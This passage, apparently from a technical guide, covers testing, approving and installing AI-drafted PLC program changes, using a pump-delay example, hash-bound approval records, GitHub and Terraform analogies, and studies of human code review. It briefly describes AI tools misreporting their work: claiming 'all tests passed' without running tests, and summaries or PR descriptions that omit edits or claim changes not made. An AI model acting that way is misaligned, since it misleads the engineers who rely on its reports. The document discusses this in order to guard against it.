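One way to check the tests is to break the program on purpose and see whether they fail. *STMutants* (Kabir, Islam and Lou, 2026) provides 108 small faults for this purpose, all in programs that still compile. They include changed time values, "less than" in place of "less than or equal", and AND swapped with OR, which matches the change to the probe logic at Taum Sauk.

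Language models were 86.1 to 94.4 percent accurate at predicting whether their own test suites would catch each fault. A plant can run the tests instead of relying on such predictions. If someone changes the 8-second delay to 9 seconds and every test still passes, the tests don't check the delay.

### Running the draft on a real controller

A test on a real controller can show whether the program finishes its scan on time. The scan-by-scan experiments could not show this, because each scan advanced a virtual clock by a fixed amount, however long the computer took. A real controller also runs the manufacturer's firmware and the code produced by the manufacturer's compiler.

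Differences between systems are often small, but some involve timers. Kim and colleagues ran the same AI-written programs on two PLC runtimes in 5,570 cases. The outputs differed at some point in 18 cases, 13 of them because of how the runtimes converted milliseconds and seconds. None of these differences changed the verdict on the task or its safety. Compilers differ more often. MATIEC rejected 31 of PLCWorld's 100 reference programs because of how they wrote type conversions or mixed numeric types. A compile result is therefore much more useful if it comes from the target controller's compiler.

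For the pump, a test on spare hardware should use the same controller model and firmware as line 1 and measure the scan time before and after the change. This test still doesn't involve the real pump. If a simulator is connected to the controller, the flow readings are only as accurate as the simulator's model, and real sensors may respond more slowly. *SemaPLC* leaves final acceptance to tests on the particular plant, with engineers in charge. Armenta, in the trade article *AI-Generated Code*, recommends the same simulations and acceptance tests for AI-written programs as for any others, and warns that code that works in normal operation may fail when an exception occurs.

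### The evidence to attach to a change request

For the pump on line 1, the change request should also contain this test evidence:

- **Versions.** The hash of the tested draft and of any special test copy, together with the versions of the compiler, firmware and plant model.
- **Expected results and their sources.** The 8 seconds comes from the request and the 12-second limit from the pump's data sheet. The list also names whoever wrote each test, including the AI tool.
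- **Compilation.** The result from the compiler for the line 1 controller, with all warnings.
- **Comparison with the baseline.** Every difference in the outputs, scan by scan.
- **Behaviour around the limit.** Flow that arrives after 7.9 seconds keeps the pump running, and no flow stops it at 8. A single scan with flow restarts the count. The pump doesn't switch itself on again after a stop.
- **An independent test.** Someone other than the drafter chooses the expected result, without taking it from the draft.
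- **Gaps.** Failed tests that the drafter considers harmless, properties that a formal checker left undecided, and tests that nobody ran.

Test evidence should come from an automatic run that the AI tool can start but not edit. Otherwise the tool could write "all tests passed" without running any tests.

A script can do most of this in minutes, so it is reasonable even for a change to one timer. Formal proof and hardware tests take more preparation, and a plant could reserve them for interlocks, new sequences and changes that affect the scan time. The independent test is worth keeping in every case, because it takes one person only a few minutes with the data sheet and, on line 2, is the item most likely to stop the change.

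## What exactly does an approver approve?

The approver now has the pump request, a diff and the test evidence. Approval has to cover one exact program, for one controller, during a limited period. If it is looser, someone can later install a different program, and the plant's records will still show it as approved.

### Descriptions, summaries and "the latest version"

Suppose the approver signs a form that reads "extend the no-flow delay on the line 1 pump to 8 seconds". Many programs fit that description. One changes only the timer value, while another also rewrites the start-up sequence. The approver probably has the small change in mind, but the signature would cover either program.

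Approving a chat summary is worse, because the AI tool that made the change also wrote the summary. The summary may leave out an edit the tool made along the way, such as a moved statement in the alarm block.

"The latest version" means a different file every time someone saves, so an approver who signs off "the latest version" on Monday has not approved the file saved on Tuesday. Food Engineering's *New Open Source and AI Tools Make Keeping Track of Machine Programming* describes how engineers tracked versions at TARGAN, which builds machines for the food industry. They saved the project as a zip file with a date in its name, and whoever combined their work copied parts from one file into another by hand. One of the company's engineers recalls that it was very easy to make a mistake.

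Software developers also treat this gap as a security problem. *Default Branch Should Require New Code Changes After Approval To Be Re-Approved*, a recommendation from the open-source security foundation OpenSSF, warns that an attacker could add dangerous code after approval, just before the change is merged into the main version. With an AI tool, the same thing can happen without an attacker, because the tool may keep editing after the approver has finished reading.

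### The approval record, field by field

An approval record closes this gap by storing the decision together with everything it depended on. For the pump on line 1 it might look like this, with invented values and shortened hashes:

| Field | Entry for the line 1 pump | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline hash | Source `4b1e`, compiled `77f0` | Identifies the program that the drafter started from |
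| Diff | `T#5s` becomes `T#8s` in one block | Lets a person see what will change |
| Proposed version hash | Source `9c07`, compiled `d2a8` | Identifies the only program that anyone may install |
| Target | Line 1 pump controller, with model and serial number | Excludes every other controller |
| Firmware and library versions | Firmware 4.1.2, pump library 3.2, engineering software 21.0.1.1 | Fixes the conditions under which the tests ran |
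| Test evidence | Hash of the report from the plant's test server | Shows which results the approver saw |
| Drafters | The AI tool, with its version, and the engineer who prompted it | Excludes both as approvers |
| Approver | The senior engineer responsible for line 1 | Shows who answers for the decision |
| Valid period | Wednesday, 06:00 to 10:00 | Ends the permission if nobody uses it |

The record needs both the diff and the two hashes, even though a script can compute the diff from the baseline and the proposed version. A person needs the diff to judge whether a change, such as a longer delay, is sensible, and the software that installs the program needs the hashes to identify the versions. The script should compute the diff directly from the two hashed versions, because a diff written by the AI tool would be just another summary.

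Each version has two hashes because the engineer reads source code and the controller runs compiled code. The software version has to be complete because "V21" alone could refer to several releases. According to Siemens' *TIA Portal V21 Updates* (2026), for example, 21.0.1.1 means the first hotfix after the first update to version 21.

An expiry time is useful because the reasons for an approval go out of date. The maintenance team might replace the pump next month with one that tolerates less time without flow, which would leave both hashes unchanged. A short approval period also ensures the installation happens when the plant has arranged for it, with an operator standing by.

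Neither the AI tool nor the drafter may edit the record. Otherwise, either could swap the approved hash for another, and the rest of the record would still look in order.

### The installation rule

Software running under the release account should check the record immediately before it loads a program. It may install a package only if all of these conditions are true:

```
    running version   = recorded baseline
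AND package           = approved version
AND controller        = recorded target
AND firmware, libraries and tools = recorded versions
AND start of period  <= current time <= expiry
AND approver is not one of the drafters
```

The release software refuses if any condition is false. If it can't determine whether a condition is true, for example because the controller doesn't respond, it should treat that condition as false.

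The rule doesn't include the diff or the test evidence. The approver uses them to decide, and both describe versions whose hashes the rule already checks. SemaPLC's hash check similarly links a delivered file to its last successful build, but it has no approver, target controller or expiry.

For the pump, suppose a technician requests the installation at 06:40 on Wednesday, while line 1 is stopped for cleaning. The controller is running `77f0`, the compiled baseline. The package's hash is `d2a8`, as approved. The serial number belongs to the line 1 controller, and the firmware, library and engineering software are the recorded versions. The time is within the period, and the senior engineer who approved the change neither wrote it nor prompted the tool. The release software therefore installs the 8-second version.

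The 8-second version then becomes the new baseline for line 1. This normally prevents anyone from using the same record twice, because the controller no longer runs `77f0`. But if someone restored the old program at 08:00, every condition would be true again, so the release software should mark each record as used.

The rule ensures only that the plant installs what the approver agreed to, not that 8 seconds is a good value. If a careless approver had signed a record for 8 seconds on line 2, all six conditions could be true, and the software would install a delay that the pump can't withstand.

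### Four refusals

Suppose, after the approval, the engineer asks the AI tool to tidy the alarm block. The tool moves two statements, and the engineer exports the package again. The new package's hash doesn't match the proposed version in the record, so the release software rejects it. The approved package still exists, and the technician can install it without a new decision. If the engineer wants the tidier alarm block as well, the drafter has to submit a new request and repeat the tests. The approver then decides again, using a diff that covers both blocks.

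A technician could also change the controller before the approved package is installed. On Tuesday night a bearing on the pump runs hot, and the technician makes an online edit that stops the pump when the bearing overheats. On Wednesday the running version no longer matches the recorded baseline. The approved package was correct on Monday, but it doesn't contain the new bearing protection, so installing it would silently remove that protection. The approver for line 1 has to decide whether to keep the edit. If the approver keeps it, it becomes part of a new baseline. The drafter then adds the 8-second delay to that baseline, and the approver decides whether to approve the result. Otherwise, someone with permission restores the old baseline, and the original record is usable again until it expires.

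In the third case, the technician selects line 2 by mistake. The target check fails because the serial number in the approval belongs to a different controller. The baseline check might also catch the mistake, but the plant can't rely on it. If both lines ran identical programs, their hashes would match, and only the target check would prevent the 8-second delay from being applied to a pump that tolerates 6 seconds. The change for line 1 doesn't need another review, because the technician only has to select the right controller. Using an 8-second delay on line 2 would require a separate request, which the safety specialist and the approver for that line should reject.

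The target field should contain the controller's serial number as well as its network address, because an engineer can give a replacement controller the same address. This adds a little work for the approver. If the line 1 controller fails on Tuesday and a technician installs a spare, the approver has to confirm the new target before Wednesday's change can go ahead.

A change to a shared library is the hardest of these cases to notice by eye. Suppose the pump program uses a timer block from a plant-wide library, and on Tuesday the library's maintainer updates it from version 3.2 to 3.3. The pump's source code hasn't changed, and the diff still contains only the new delay. But if the release software has to recompile the program before loading it, the controller would receive timer code that nobody has tested with this pump. The software blocks the load because the library version no longer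 matches the record. The maintainer may have had good reasons to approve version 3.3, but that approval covered only the library. The drafter has to rebuild and retest the pump program, and the approver for line 1 has to decide again. If the plant has kept version 3.2, building with that version avoids repeating the tests and approval.

### Diffs of drawings, project files and compiled code

So far the diff has been one line of Structured Text, which is an easy case. A lot of controller code is graphical, such as function block diagrams and ladder logic, which represents a program as rungs of contacts and coils, much like an electrical circuit. Brandon Stiffler of Beckhoff points out in the Food Engineering article that Git, the version control program most software developers use, was designed to track text files, not ladder diagrams.

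The file format can also make a change hard to review. Siemens' TIA Portal saves its projects in a binary format, which people can't read as text. otomakeit's *The Complete Guide to Version Control for TIA Portal Projects* (2025), written by a practising automation engineer, explains that if someone puts such a project into Git and changes one line of ladder logic, Git reports only that the "binary files differ". The approver learns that something has changed, which the hash had already shown, but not what.

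One remedy is a tool that draws both versions of a diagram and highlights the differences. TARGAN bought such a tool from Copia Automation, and the engineer who complained about the zip files calls visual comparison one of its biggest benefits. The tool does give reviewers something they can examine, but his praise is weak evidence that they find more errors with it, because he is a satisfied customer in a trade magazine.

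Two exports of the same program can list its blocks in a different order or contain different time stamps. An ordinary text comparison may then show hundreds of changed lines, and the approver could easily overlook the one that contains `T#8s`. A script can sort the blocks and remove the time stamps before the comparison, but it must leave the statements inside each block unchanged because their order matters. The approver can read the cleaned-up text, but the release software should still check the hash of the exact package.

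Finally, the approver reads source code, but the controller runs a compiled package. The same source can produce different compiled code with another compiler version, another setting or a newer library. A drafter could also submit harmless source with a package built from something else, by accident or on purpose. To prevent this, the plant can compile the submitted source on a build server that neither the drafter nor the AI tool controls, and put the hash of the resulting package in the record.

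Some compilers always produce the same bytes from the same source, so anyone can repeat the compilation and confirm that the package matches the approved source. Other compilers insert the time or a random identifier, so two correct builds have different hashes. The plant then has to store the package that the server built before approval and install that exact file.

### Source Documents and what they leave out

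Text formats for graphical programs make the approver's reading easier. Siemens' format, SIMATIC Source Documents, started with ladder logic, according to the company's slides *TIA Portal V20 Technische Folien* (2024). Version 21 of TIA Portal can also export function block diagrams, Structured Text, data blocks and mixed-language blocks, according to Siemens' *TIA Portal V21 combines engineering efficiency with higher plant availability* (2025). Antomatix adds that the format covers the safety variants of these languages.

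The newer format does seem to make changes easier to review. The earlier export format for ladder logic was XML, a general-purpose text format full of tags. otomakeit calls differences between such files practically unreadable and reports that the newer format lets an engineer understand a change at a glance.

CAD NEWS's *Kontinuierlicher Zugriff auf neue Software* reports that Source Documents cover hardware configuration only from version 21.1, which Siemens scheduled for download at the end of November 2026. If an AI tool extended the delay in the pump example and also changed which input the controller reads as the flow sensor, a text diff without the hardware configuration would show only the new delay. The pump could then run without liquid while the controller reads some other signal as flow.

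According to Automation World's *Siemens Expands Automation Portfolio Toward AI-Powered, Autonomous Production*, AI systems can also process the extended documents. The new format will therefore make the hardware configuration easier for AI tools to change as well as easier for reviewers to check. A plant that adopts it should add these files to its diff before letting a tool edit them.

Several practical traps remain:

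- **Operator screens.** otomakeit reports that the version control interface in version 20 exports neither hardware configuration nor operator screens, and recommends a full project archive at major milestones. The two reports on version 21.1 mention only hardware configuration as an addition. A plant that changes a screen may still need to compare screenshots or project archives.
- **New blocks.** In version 21, TIA Portal doesn't export a newly created block automatically, and the engineer has to drag it into the export area first. If an AI tool adds a block and the engineer forgets this step, the text diff won't contain it. A script can compare the list of blocks in the project with the list of exported files.
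- **Paired files.** One exported block can produce two files. mau_reis (2025), a user on Siemens' support forum, found a `.s7dcl` and a `.s7res` file and wasn't sure whether an import needs both. The hash in the approval record should cover both of them.
- **Direction.** The engineer chooses whether TIA Portal copies changes from the project to the text files or the other way round. The wrong choice could overwrite an approved edit with older text, so the plant should export again from the final project and compare the result.

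Version 21.1 also affects the software field of the record. CAD NEWS explains that a new version of TIA Portal used to force customers to upgrade and revalidate their projects. Siemens now gives customers continuous access to the latest release within the version 21 line and presents the end of repeated validation as a saving, which it probably is for most projects. But if each workstation updates itself whenever a release appears, the software version will often change between approval and installation. The plant should choose when to update and keep the build server on a fixed version between updates.

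### GitHub's stale approvals

Software developers have tied approvals to exact changes for years, and their tools show what is practical. On GitHub, a website where teams store code in Git and review it, a developer proposes a change as a pull request. A colleague can approve the pull request before the change is merged, or added to the main version of the code.

GitHub's *About protected branches* says that GitHub records the diff as it was when the reviewer approved it. If the diff later changes and the team has switched on the relevant setting, GitHub dismisses the approval as stale, and nobody can merge the change until someone approves it again. With that setting on, the tidied alarm block would lose its approval.

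GitHub's *Security enhancements to required approvals on pull requests* (2023) describes stricter rules for approvals. An approval now counts only for the pull request on which the reviewer gave it. GitHub also dismisses the approval if the merge base changes. The merge base is the most recent version that the proposed change and the main code have in common. If a developer performs the merge on their own computer, GitHub rejects the result if its contents differ from the merge that GitHub would have made. These checks resemble the baseline and package conditions in the installation rule.

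GitHub's rule on who can approve a change is less strict than a plant needs. Teams can require approval from someone other than the last person to edit the change. Houwing, in *What's GitHub's new require approval of the most recent push policy all*, notes that if a reviewer applies a few suggested corrections, that reviewer's approval is no longer enough on its own. A plant's approver must not edit the draft for the same reason. But the setting excludes only the last editor, so if an AI tool submits the last edit from its own account, the engineer who prompted it can still approve the change. The approval record avoids this by listing both the tool and the engineer as drafters.

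GitHub also allows exceptions that a plant should switch off. By default, its branch rules don't apply to administrators. A required test counts as passed if the system skips it, and anyone with permission to edit the code can report a test result unless the team names one trusted source. UKHSA's *Branch protection rules*, from the UK's public health agency, show that stricter settings are workable as policy. They require teams to dismiss stale approvals and forbid them to bypass pull requests.

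The analogy doesn't extend to the controller, because a merge changes text in a repository and GitHub compares the proposed change only with other text there. The technician's bearing protection exists only in the line 1 controller, so the merge base would not change and the approval would remain valid. These branch rules also have no field for a serial number or an expiry time. A plant can use GitHub to review the source and keep its history, but its release software still has to check the controller before installation.

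### Terraform's saved plans

Terraform is a closer parallel to an industrial installation. This HashiCorp program creates and changes servers, networks and other computing infrastructure from a written description. It first produces a plan listing the operations it would carry out, and can save that plan for later. HashiCorp's *Create a Terraform plan* gives a reason for saving it that would also suit a plant, which is to ensure that the changes Terraform applies match the ones the team approved, even if another machine applies them at another time.

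This guarantee depends on using the saved plan. According to HashiCorp's *terraform apply command*, anyone who starts an installation without one gets a newly computed plan, which may differ from the one the team read last week. Terraform then asks for confirmation, unless the user has switched that off. With a saved plan, it proceeds without asking, so approval has to happen beforehand. The saved plan works much like the stored package for the pump.

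A saved plan can also go stale. In the HashiCorp forum thread *Question on "Error: Saved plan is stale"*, a user explains how Terraform detects this. Terraform keeps a record of the infrastructure it manages. Successive records share a fixed identifier, the lineage, and each new record has a higher serial number. The plan file contains the lineage and serial number of the record it was based on. Before applying the plan, Terraform retrieves the latest record and refuses to continue unless both values match.

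If two engineers save plans from record 41 and one of them applies a change that creates record 42, the other plan becomes stale. Applying a plan that changes nothing creates no new record, so the other plan remains usable. The pump's baseline hash, like the serial number, prevents an engineer from installing a change worked out for a situation that no longer exists.

Terraform also has a counterpart to the shared-library refusal. When its add-ons differ from the ones used for the plan, it shows an error message with instructions to create a new plan (Satish B, 2026, *Getting error (Inconsistent dependency lock file) while terraform apply with Github actions*). HashiCorp's *Running Terraform in automation* advises teams that plan on one machine and apply on another to archive the entire working directory and restore it at the same location. A plant should likewise store the libraries and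 compiler settings with the approved package, since the program file alone may not be enough to reproduce that package.

The serial number, however, describes Terraform's record, not the live equipment. IBM's support pages for Terraform explain that Terraform can detect outside changes when it refreshes its record, which it normally does while making a plan. If someone changes a server by hand after that, Terraform hasn't created a new record, so the serial number stays the same and the saved plan doesn't count as stale. For teams that skip confirmation, HashiCorp recommends making sure nobody can change the infrastructure outside Terraform.

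A plant can't easily follow that recommendation. Technicians sometimes have to edit a controller at night, and Stiffler notes that automation engineers typically have "unfettered access to the active runtime code". The first condition of the installation rule therefore has to compare against the program in the controller itself. A plant that compared only its own records would overwrite the bearing protection, just as Terraform might overwrite the manual change to the server.

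### The cost of approving again

Strict matching can produce a lot of repeated work. Bazarova, in *Why are my reviews being dismissed in my pipeline?*, describes teams that approve several pull requests, merge the first one and then find that GitHub has dismissed all the other approvals, though nobody edited those changes. In a plant, the same would happen to every approved change waiting for the same controller.

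If 10 changes share a baseline and the approver looks at all the remaining ones again after each installation, the total number of decisions is

10 + 9 + 8 + … + 1 = 55.

People find ways around a rule this burdensome. In *Can not merge pull requests after approval due to The merge-base changed*, a discussion on GitHub, one user reports solving the problem by switching the protection off. Engineers in a plant might instead share the password to the release account.

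The problem is probably smaller for most controllers than for busy software teams. Stiffler points out that machines last longer than ordinary software and receive significant changes much less often. A controller with two changes a month will rarely have several approvals waiting. During commissioning there may be dozens waiting, and AI tools could make such backlogs more common outside commissioning by speeding up drafting.

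Some software teams keep an approval as long as the diff stays the same. Graphite's *dismiss-stale-approvals*, an add-on for GitHub, works this way. Mergify, another add-on, keeps approvals when it moves a change to a newer baseline itself. This is reasonable for many office programs but would be dangerous for the pump.

Suppose a colleague has added a filter to the flow signal on line 1 because the sensor flickers. The program now treats flow as absent only after 5 seconds without flow. With the old 5-second delay, the pump stops after 10 seconds without liquid, within its 12-second limit. The 8-second delay was also safe on its own, but combined with the filter it lets the pump run dry for 13 seconds, which exceeds the limit. The diff for the delay still goes from `T#5s` to `T#8s`, so a rule that compares only diffs would keep the approval. The baseline hash has changed, so the installation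 rule would block the change until someone has considered the filter and the new delay together.

A better way to save time is to make the second decision quicker. The approver has already read the diff and mainly needs to know what has changed around it. Terraform has no direct way to compare two plans, but a reply in *Showing what has changed on stale plan* suggests printing both as text and comparing them. A plant's review system could similarly show the approver a message such as "Your change is the same as before, and the flow filter is new." Reading that takes a minute or two, and in this example it would reveal the problem.

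Plants can also batch changes. The drafter combines the week's approved requests for line 1 into a single package, runs the tests on it and submits it for approval. Ten changes then need one decision instead of as many as 55. Batching also makes the tests more realistic, because they cover the changes together. But the approver has to read a longer diff, and urgent changes may have to wait. If something goes wrong after installation, the cause is harder to find, and restoring the old program removes all ten changes at once. Batches work best with small changes to unrelated parts of a program, and they should not include changes to interlocks.

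GitHub's merge queue is a compromise that tests each change against the latest version of the code plus the changes ahead of it in the queue. A plant could also approve its changes in a fixed order, each based on the version that the previous one will produce. The approvals remain valid as long as everything goes to plan. If the third of ten changes fails its acceptance test, the seven after it need new baselines and new approvals.

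For settings that engineers adjust often, the approval record can hold a pre-approved range, such as 5 to 10 seconds for the delay on line 1. The release software then replaces the exact package check with this one:

```
    program with the delay blanked out = recorded program with the delay blanked out
AND 5 seconds <= delay <= 10 seconds
```

The baseline check also ignores the current delay. The other conditions stay the same. An engineer can now change the delay from 5 seconds to 8, and later to 7, without another decision from the approver. Nobody can use the range to change the alarm block, because that would alter the rest of the program. The comparison is simpler if the delay is stored in a setpoint table, because changing it then leaves the compiled program the same.

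The range is safe only while the assumptions behind it hold. With the new flow filter, even an 8-second delay would be too long, and a 10-second delay would let the pump run for 15 seconds without liquid. Any other change to the program therefore has to cancel the range until the approver renews it, which brings back some of the repeated work. Replacing the pump has to cancel the range too, but a hash can't detect a new pump, so the maintenance procedure needs a step for this. Two ranges that are each safe alone can also be unsafe in combination, as with the delay and the filter.

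People may also stop asking why a value keeps changing. If a sticking valve delays the liquid a little more each month, an engineer or an AI tool could raise the delay setting from 5 seconds to 10 in small steps within the approved range, and nobody would repair the valve. A plant can limit how many changes anyone may make within the range before the approver reviews it again, and each change should still leave a record of the old value, the new value and the reason.

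## Can human reviewers catch the errors that matter?

An approval record shows that someone agreed to an exact program, but that person may not have read the diff or may not have known enough to see what was wrong with it. If approvers let everything through, the approval step delays the AI tool's changes without catching any errors. This is the most serious objection to separating drafting from approval, and a fair amount of evidence supports it, nearly all from office software.

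### Twice the changes, half the comments

In June 2025 the technology chief of a mid-sized business software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity, measured in merged pull requests, within twelve months. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, the average active developer was submitting 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times the figure for early 2025. AI may not account for all of that increase, since developers chose when to start using it. The paper's main estimate of AI's effect is a 1.46-fold increase.

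The company's total number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times. Each reviewer therefore had about twice as many to handle, and the reviews changed:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review that includes a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| A human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
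| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while their silent approvals roughly doubled. A reviewer can read a change closely and have nothing to add, but people with twice the load are unlikely to have read everything as carefully as before.

Even so, the company's rough measures of quality changed little. The share of pull requests that merged fell from 91 to 85 percent, and the share that were reverts, meaning changes that undo an earlier one, fell slightly. This is evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but it doesn't show that the remaining review was good enough. A steady merge rate means little if reviewers have become more lenient, and the revert rate can fall while the number of reverts rises. The researchers estimate that AI use multiplied each developer's reverts by 1.4 and all their pull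 requests by 1.8. That is 40 percent more reverts per developer, even though their share of pull requests fell to 1.4 ÷ 1.8 = 0.78 of its old level.

Reverts also reflect only the mistakes that someone noticed. The 8-second delay on line 2 could run for weeks before a valve sticks, and until then nobody would have a reason to revert it. In an office program with many users, someone often finds a fault within days, but protective logic in a plant may do nothing visible until the equipment malfunctions.

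*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found no recorded review for 61 percent of 33,596 pull requests that AI agents had written in popular open-source projects, although some maintainers may have looked without leaving a comment. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that, across 224 organisations, people other than the author reviewed about 80 percent of ordinary pull requests, and that the rate for AI-written ones was typically 8 percentage points lower. Weighting the figures by contributor removed that gap, so it may come from the habits of a few prolific people.

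A plant can block unreviewed changes by refusing to install anything without an approval, but it has no similar way to make the approver pay attention.

### How many planted errors people find

*The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) reports an experiment in which 35 participants searched programs for small planted changes.

| Code | Planted changes found | Average time for each |
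|---|---|---|
| Written by the participant | 88.5% | 37 seconds |
| Produced by the participant with a language model | 80% | 60 seconds |
| Never seen before | 66.9% | 109 seconds |

An independent approver is in the same position as the participants in the last row. They missed one planted change in three, whereas the earlier calculation about shared misreadings assumed that such a checker misses one wrong draft in ten. If one draft in 20 is wrong, the higher miss rate would let an error through in one change in 60 instead of one in 200.

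The same table could support letting the engineer who prompted the tool approve the result, because that engineer finds more slips. But the engineer can't notice a misreading that the draft shares. If a fraction *s* of wrong drafts comes from such misreadings, the engineer misses

*s* + (1 − *s*) × 0.20

of all wrong drafts. The independent approver misses about 0.33 whatever *s* is, provided that they know the facts about the pump. The two are equal when *s* is about 0.16, so the independent approver does better once more than roughly one wrong draft in six comes from a misreading.

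The plant can also have both the engineer and the approver check each draft. Suppose half of the wrong drafts come from misreadings, and the two reviewers tend to miss different errors. The engineer alone would miss 60 percent of the wrong drafts and the approver alone 33 percent, but together they would miss about 20 percent. This is a good reason to have the engineer read the draft carefully before submitting it.

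These figures are only a rough guide. The participants were looking for planted changes, while an approver usually expects the draft to be fine. Remembering the code also helped the participants a lot, and a diff gives an approver some of the same help by showing the old line beside the new one.

Whether reviewers catch errors seems to depend more on how complex the code is than on who wrote it. In *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (2026), 385 participants decided whether to accept a proposed code correction. They accepted wrong corrections more often when the code was complex. Labelling the correction as the work of a human or an AI had no statistically supported effect.

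Labelling code as AI-generated can change how long reviewers look at it. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eye movements of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed code. All of the code was human-written, but the researchers labelled some parts as the output of a language model. Participants looked at the labelled parts for longer, by up to 60 percent for more complex code, but their eye movements did not suggest that they read those parts more thoroughly. The study did not measure how many faults they found, so it is unclear whether the extra time helped.

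Reviewers say they are stricter with AI-written changes. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners for *Plausible Is Not Enough*, and 61.1 percent said they require more evidence for AI-written changes. If some doubt remained, 43.9 percent said they would block an AI-written change, compared with 19.4 percent for a human-written one. These answers are self-reported, and they don't fit well with the silent approvals at the company that He and colleagues studied. Both could be true if reviewers are strict with the changes they have time to review.

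None of these experiments used control engineers or PLC code, and a comparable experiment that did is hard to find. Reviewers of PLC changes could do better or worse than these results suggest. Controllers usually change less often than office software, and a change like the pump's fits on one line, so an approver may have more time for each change. But a line of PLC code is harder to judge on its own, and the fact that makes a change wrong is often not in the code.

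### When the approver sees an AI's opinion first

People relied too much on machines long before language models existed. A 1997 article by Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley, cited by He and colleagues, distinguished the misuse of automation, where people trust it too much, from disuse, where they ignore it when it would have helped. Researchers call the tendency to trust automation too much automation bias. It can lead someone to accept a wrong suggestion, or to miss a problem because the machine did not flag it.

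The second of these mistakes appeared in an experiment by Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*. They planted faults in small Java and Python programs and gave them to 29 developers, who completed 72 reviews. In a third of the reviews, the developer started with comments from ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-4. Those comments identified an average of 42 percent of the planted faults, and reviewers kept most of them. Yet the finished reviews identified a median of 50 percent of the faults, the same as reviews by developers who started without comments. These developers concentrated on the places ChatGPT had mentioned, found hardly any other planted faults, and didn't save time.

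Current models would probably find more of the faults. That would improve results on average, but the remaining faults might be harder to catch because people have less reason to keep searching when a tool is usually right. Tufano and colleagues suggest showing the automated review only after the reviewer has submitted their own comments. Their experiment didn't test that order, but adopting it would take almost no effort. On the pump change, the approver would write down what they think the diff does and whether the value is acceptable before opening the AI's comments.

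### What an approver needs to know

Reviewers who know only the code can't recognize some mistakes. In *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), AI models reviewed short functions, each with one planted fault. A Claude model found all five textbook mistakes, such as a wrong leap-year rule, in every run. Other functions were wrong only under the rules of a particular industry. One triggered aircraft maintenance only after the limits for flying hours and flight cycles had both passed, when the rule requires it after either. Detection of these industry-specific faults ranged from 0 to 100 percent, depending on the model and how obscure the rule was. The experiments were very small and had no human reviewers, but a person who doesn't know the rule has the same problem.

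An approver for the pump therefore needs more than the ability to read Structured Text. They should be able to answer these questions without asking the AI tool:

- Why does someone want this change? If the answer is false stops at start-up, the approver can ask whether the delay has to be longer all the time or only during the first minute.
- What else depends on the pump? An interlock might hold a heater off until the pump has stopped, or rely on the pump to cool something. The diff contains one line, so the drafter has to list the interlocks that read or set the same signals.
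- What happens in the unusual cases? Copia, which sells version control for PLC programs, gives the example of a motor whose start and stop buttons someone presses at once, or one that is already in a fault state.
- Which tests failed along the way? If the tool needed six attempts to pass the restart test, that part of the program deserves a closer look even though the final result is a pass.
- How much does the equipment tolerate? On line 2 this is the only question that reveals the mistake.

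In the survey by Rahman and colleagues, 55.2 percent of respondents said that reasoning through critical cases themselves was sufficient evidence to approve an AI-written change, compared with 28.5 percent for a human-written one. This method works only if the reviewer can think of the critical cases. A plant could test a prospective approver by asking them to explain, without looking at the draft, what happens in such a case, for example what a pump does if its flow sensor fails.

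Reviewers' knowledge of the code may fade as AI tools write more of it. Participants in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* knew their own code best, and engineers who rarely write programs themselves will know fewer programs that well. After a few years, every reviewer could be reading unfamiliar code. Having engineers write some changes by hand, especially to interlocks, would slow this loss but take up some of the time the tool was meant to save.

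### AI-written explanations of a diff

Vendors now offer tools that explain changes to the reviewer. Automation World's *Software Defined Automation Inc. Adds AI Capabilities* describes one called AI Difference Explanation, which produces a readable summary of what changed between two versions, why someone probably changed it and how it may affect the system. Software Defined Automation intends it to speed up code reviews, troubleshooting and audit preparation. The article gives no figures for its accuracy.

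A summary like this could help with graphical code, or with a project whose blocks an export has reordered. It could also point a maintenance manager to a change they would never have found in the code. But the reason it gives for a change is a guess. For the line 2 pump, it might read "delay increased to avoid unnecessary stops at start-up", which is plausible and accurate as far as it goes, but wouldn't help protect a pump that tolerates 6 seconds. If the tool that drafted the change also writes the explanation, it will probably repeat its own misreading.

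Studies of office software suggest that AI-written descriptions of code changes are mostly accurate. Gong, Pinna and colleagues compared descriptions with the actual changes in 23,247 pull requests and found a serious mismatch in 1.7 percent (*Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, 2026). The rate ranged from 0.4 to 8.7 percent depending on the agent. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) also found that descriptions generally matched the code.

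The 1.7 percent figure is probably too low for a plant's purposes. Gong and colleagues used an automatic score that caught only about 55 percent of the clear mismatches in a sample they had checked by hand. It relied on checks such as whether a description mentioned tests when no test file had changed, so it would miss a description that gave 8 seconds when the code contained 80. People classified 432 partly or wholly mismatched descriptions, of which 45.4 percent claimed changes that were not there and 22 percent left out significant ones. Omissions are worse for an approver because an unmentioned change is easier to overlook than a claimed change that is missing from the diff.

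A plant can test an explanation tool before relying on it. Khatib, Vasilescu and colleagues (2026), in *Using Mutation-Analysis to Examine an LLM's Ability to Summarize Code*, have a model summarise a program, make a small change to the logic and check whether the new summary reflects it. They warn that models often describe what code appears to be for rather than what it does. An engineer could run the same test on the plant's own programs by changing a delay, swapping an AND for an OR or removing a reset, and counting how often the explanation mentions the change.

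A script can list every changed block beside the explanation and mark those missing from it. This catches omitted blocks, but not a wrong number inside a block that the explanation covers. The approver still has to read the diff, preferably before the explanation.

### What might help

The most obvious remedy is to limit the size of a change. *The effects of change decomposition on code review* (2018) tested something close to this by splitting a mixed change into coherent parts. Reviewers reported fewer false problems but did not find more of the real ones. The finding that complex code makes people accept wrong corrections is a better argument for a limit, though it concerns complexity more than length. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, so a limit might at least keep changes from growing as tools produce code faster.

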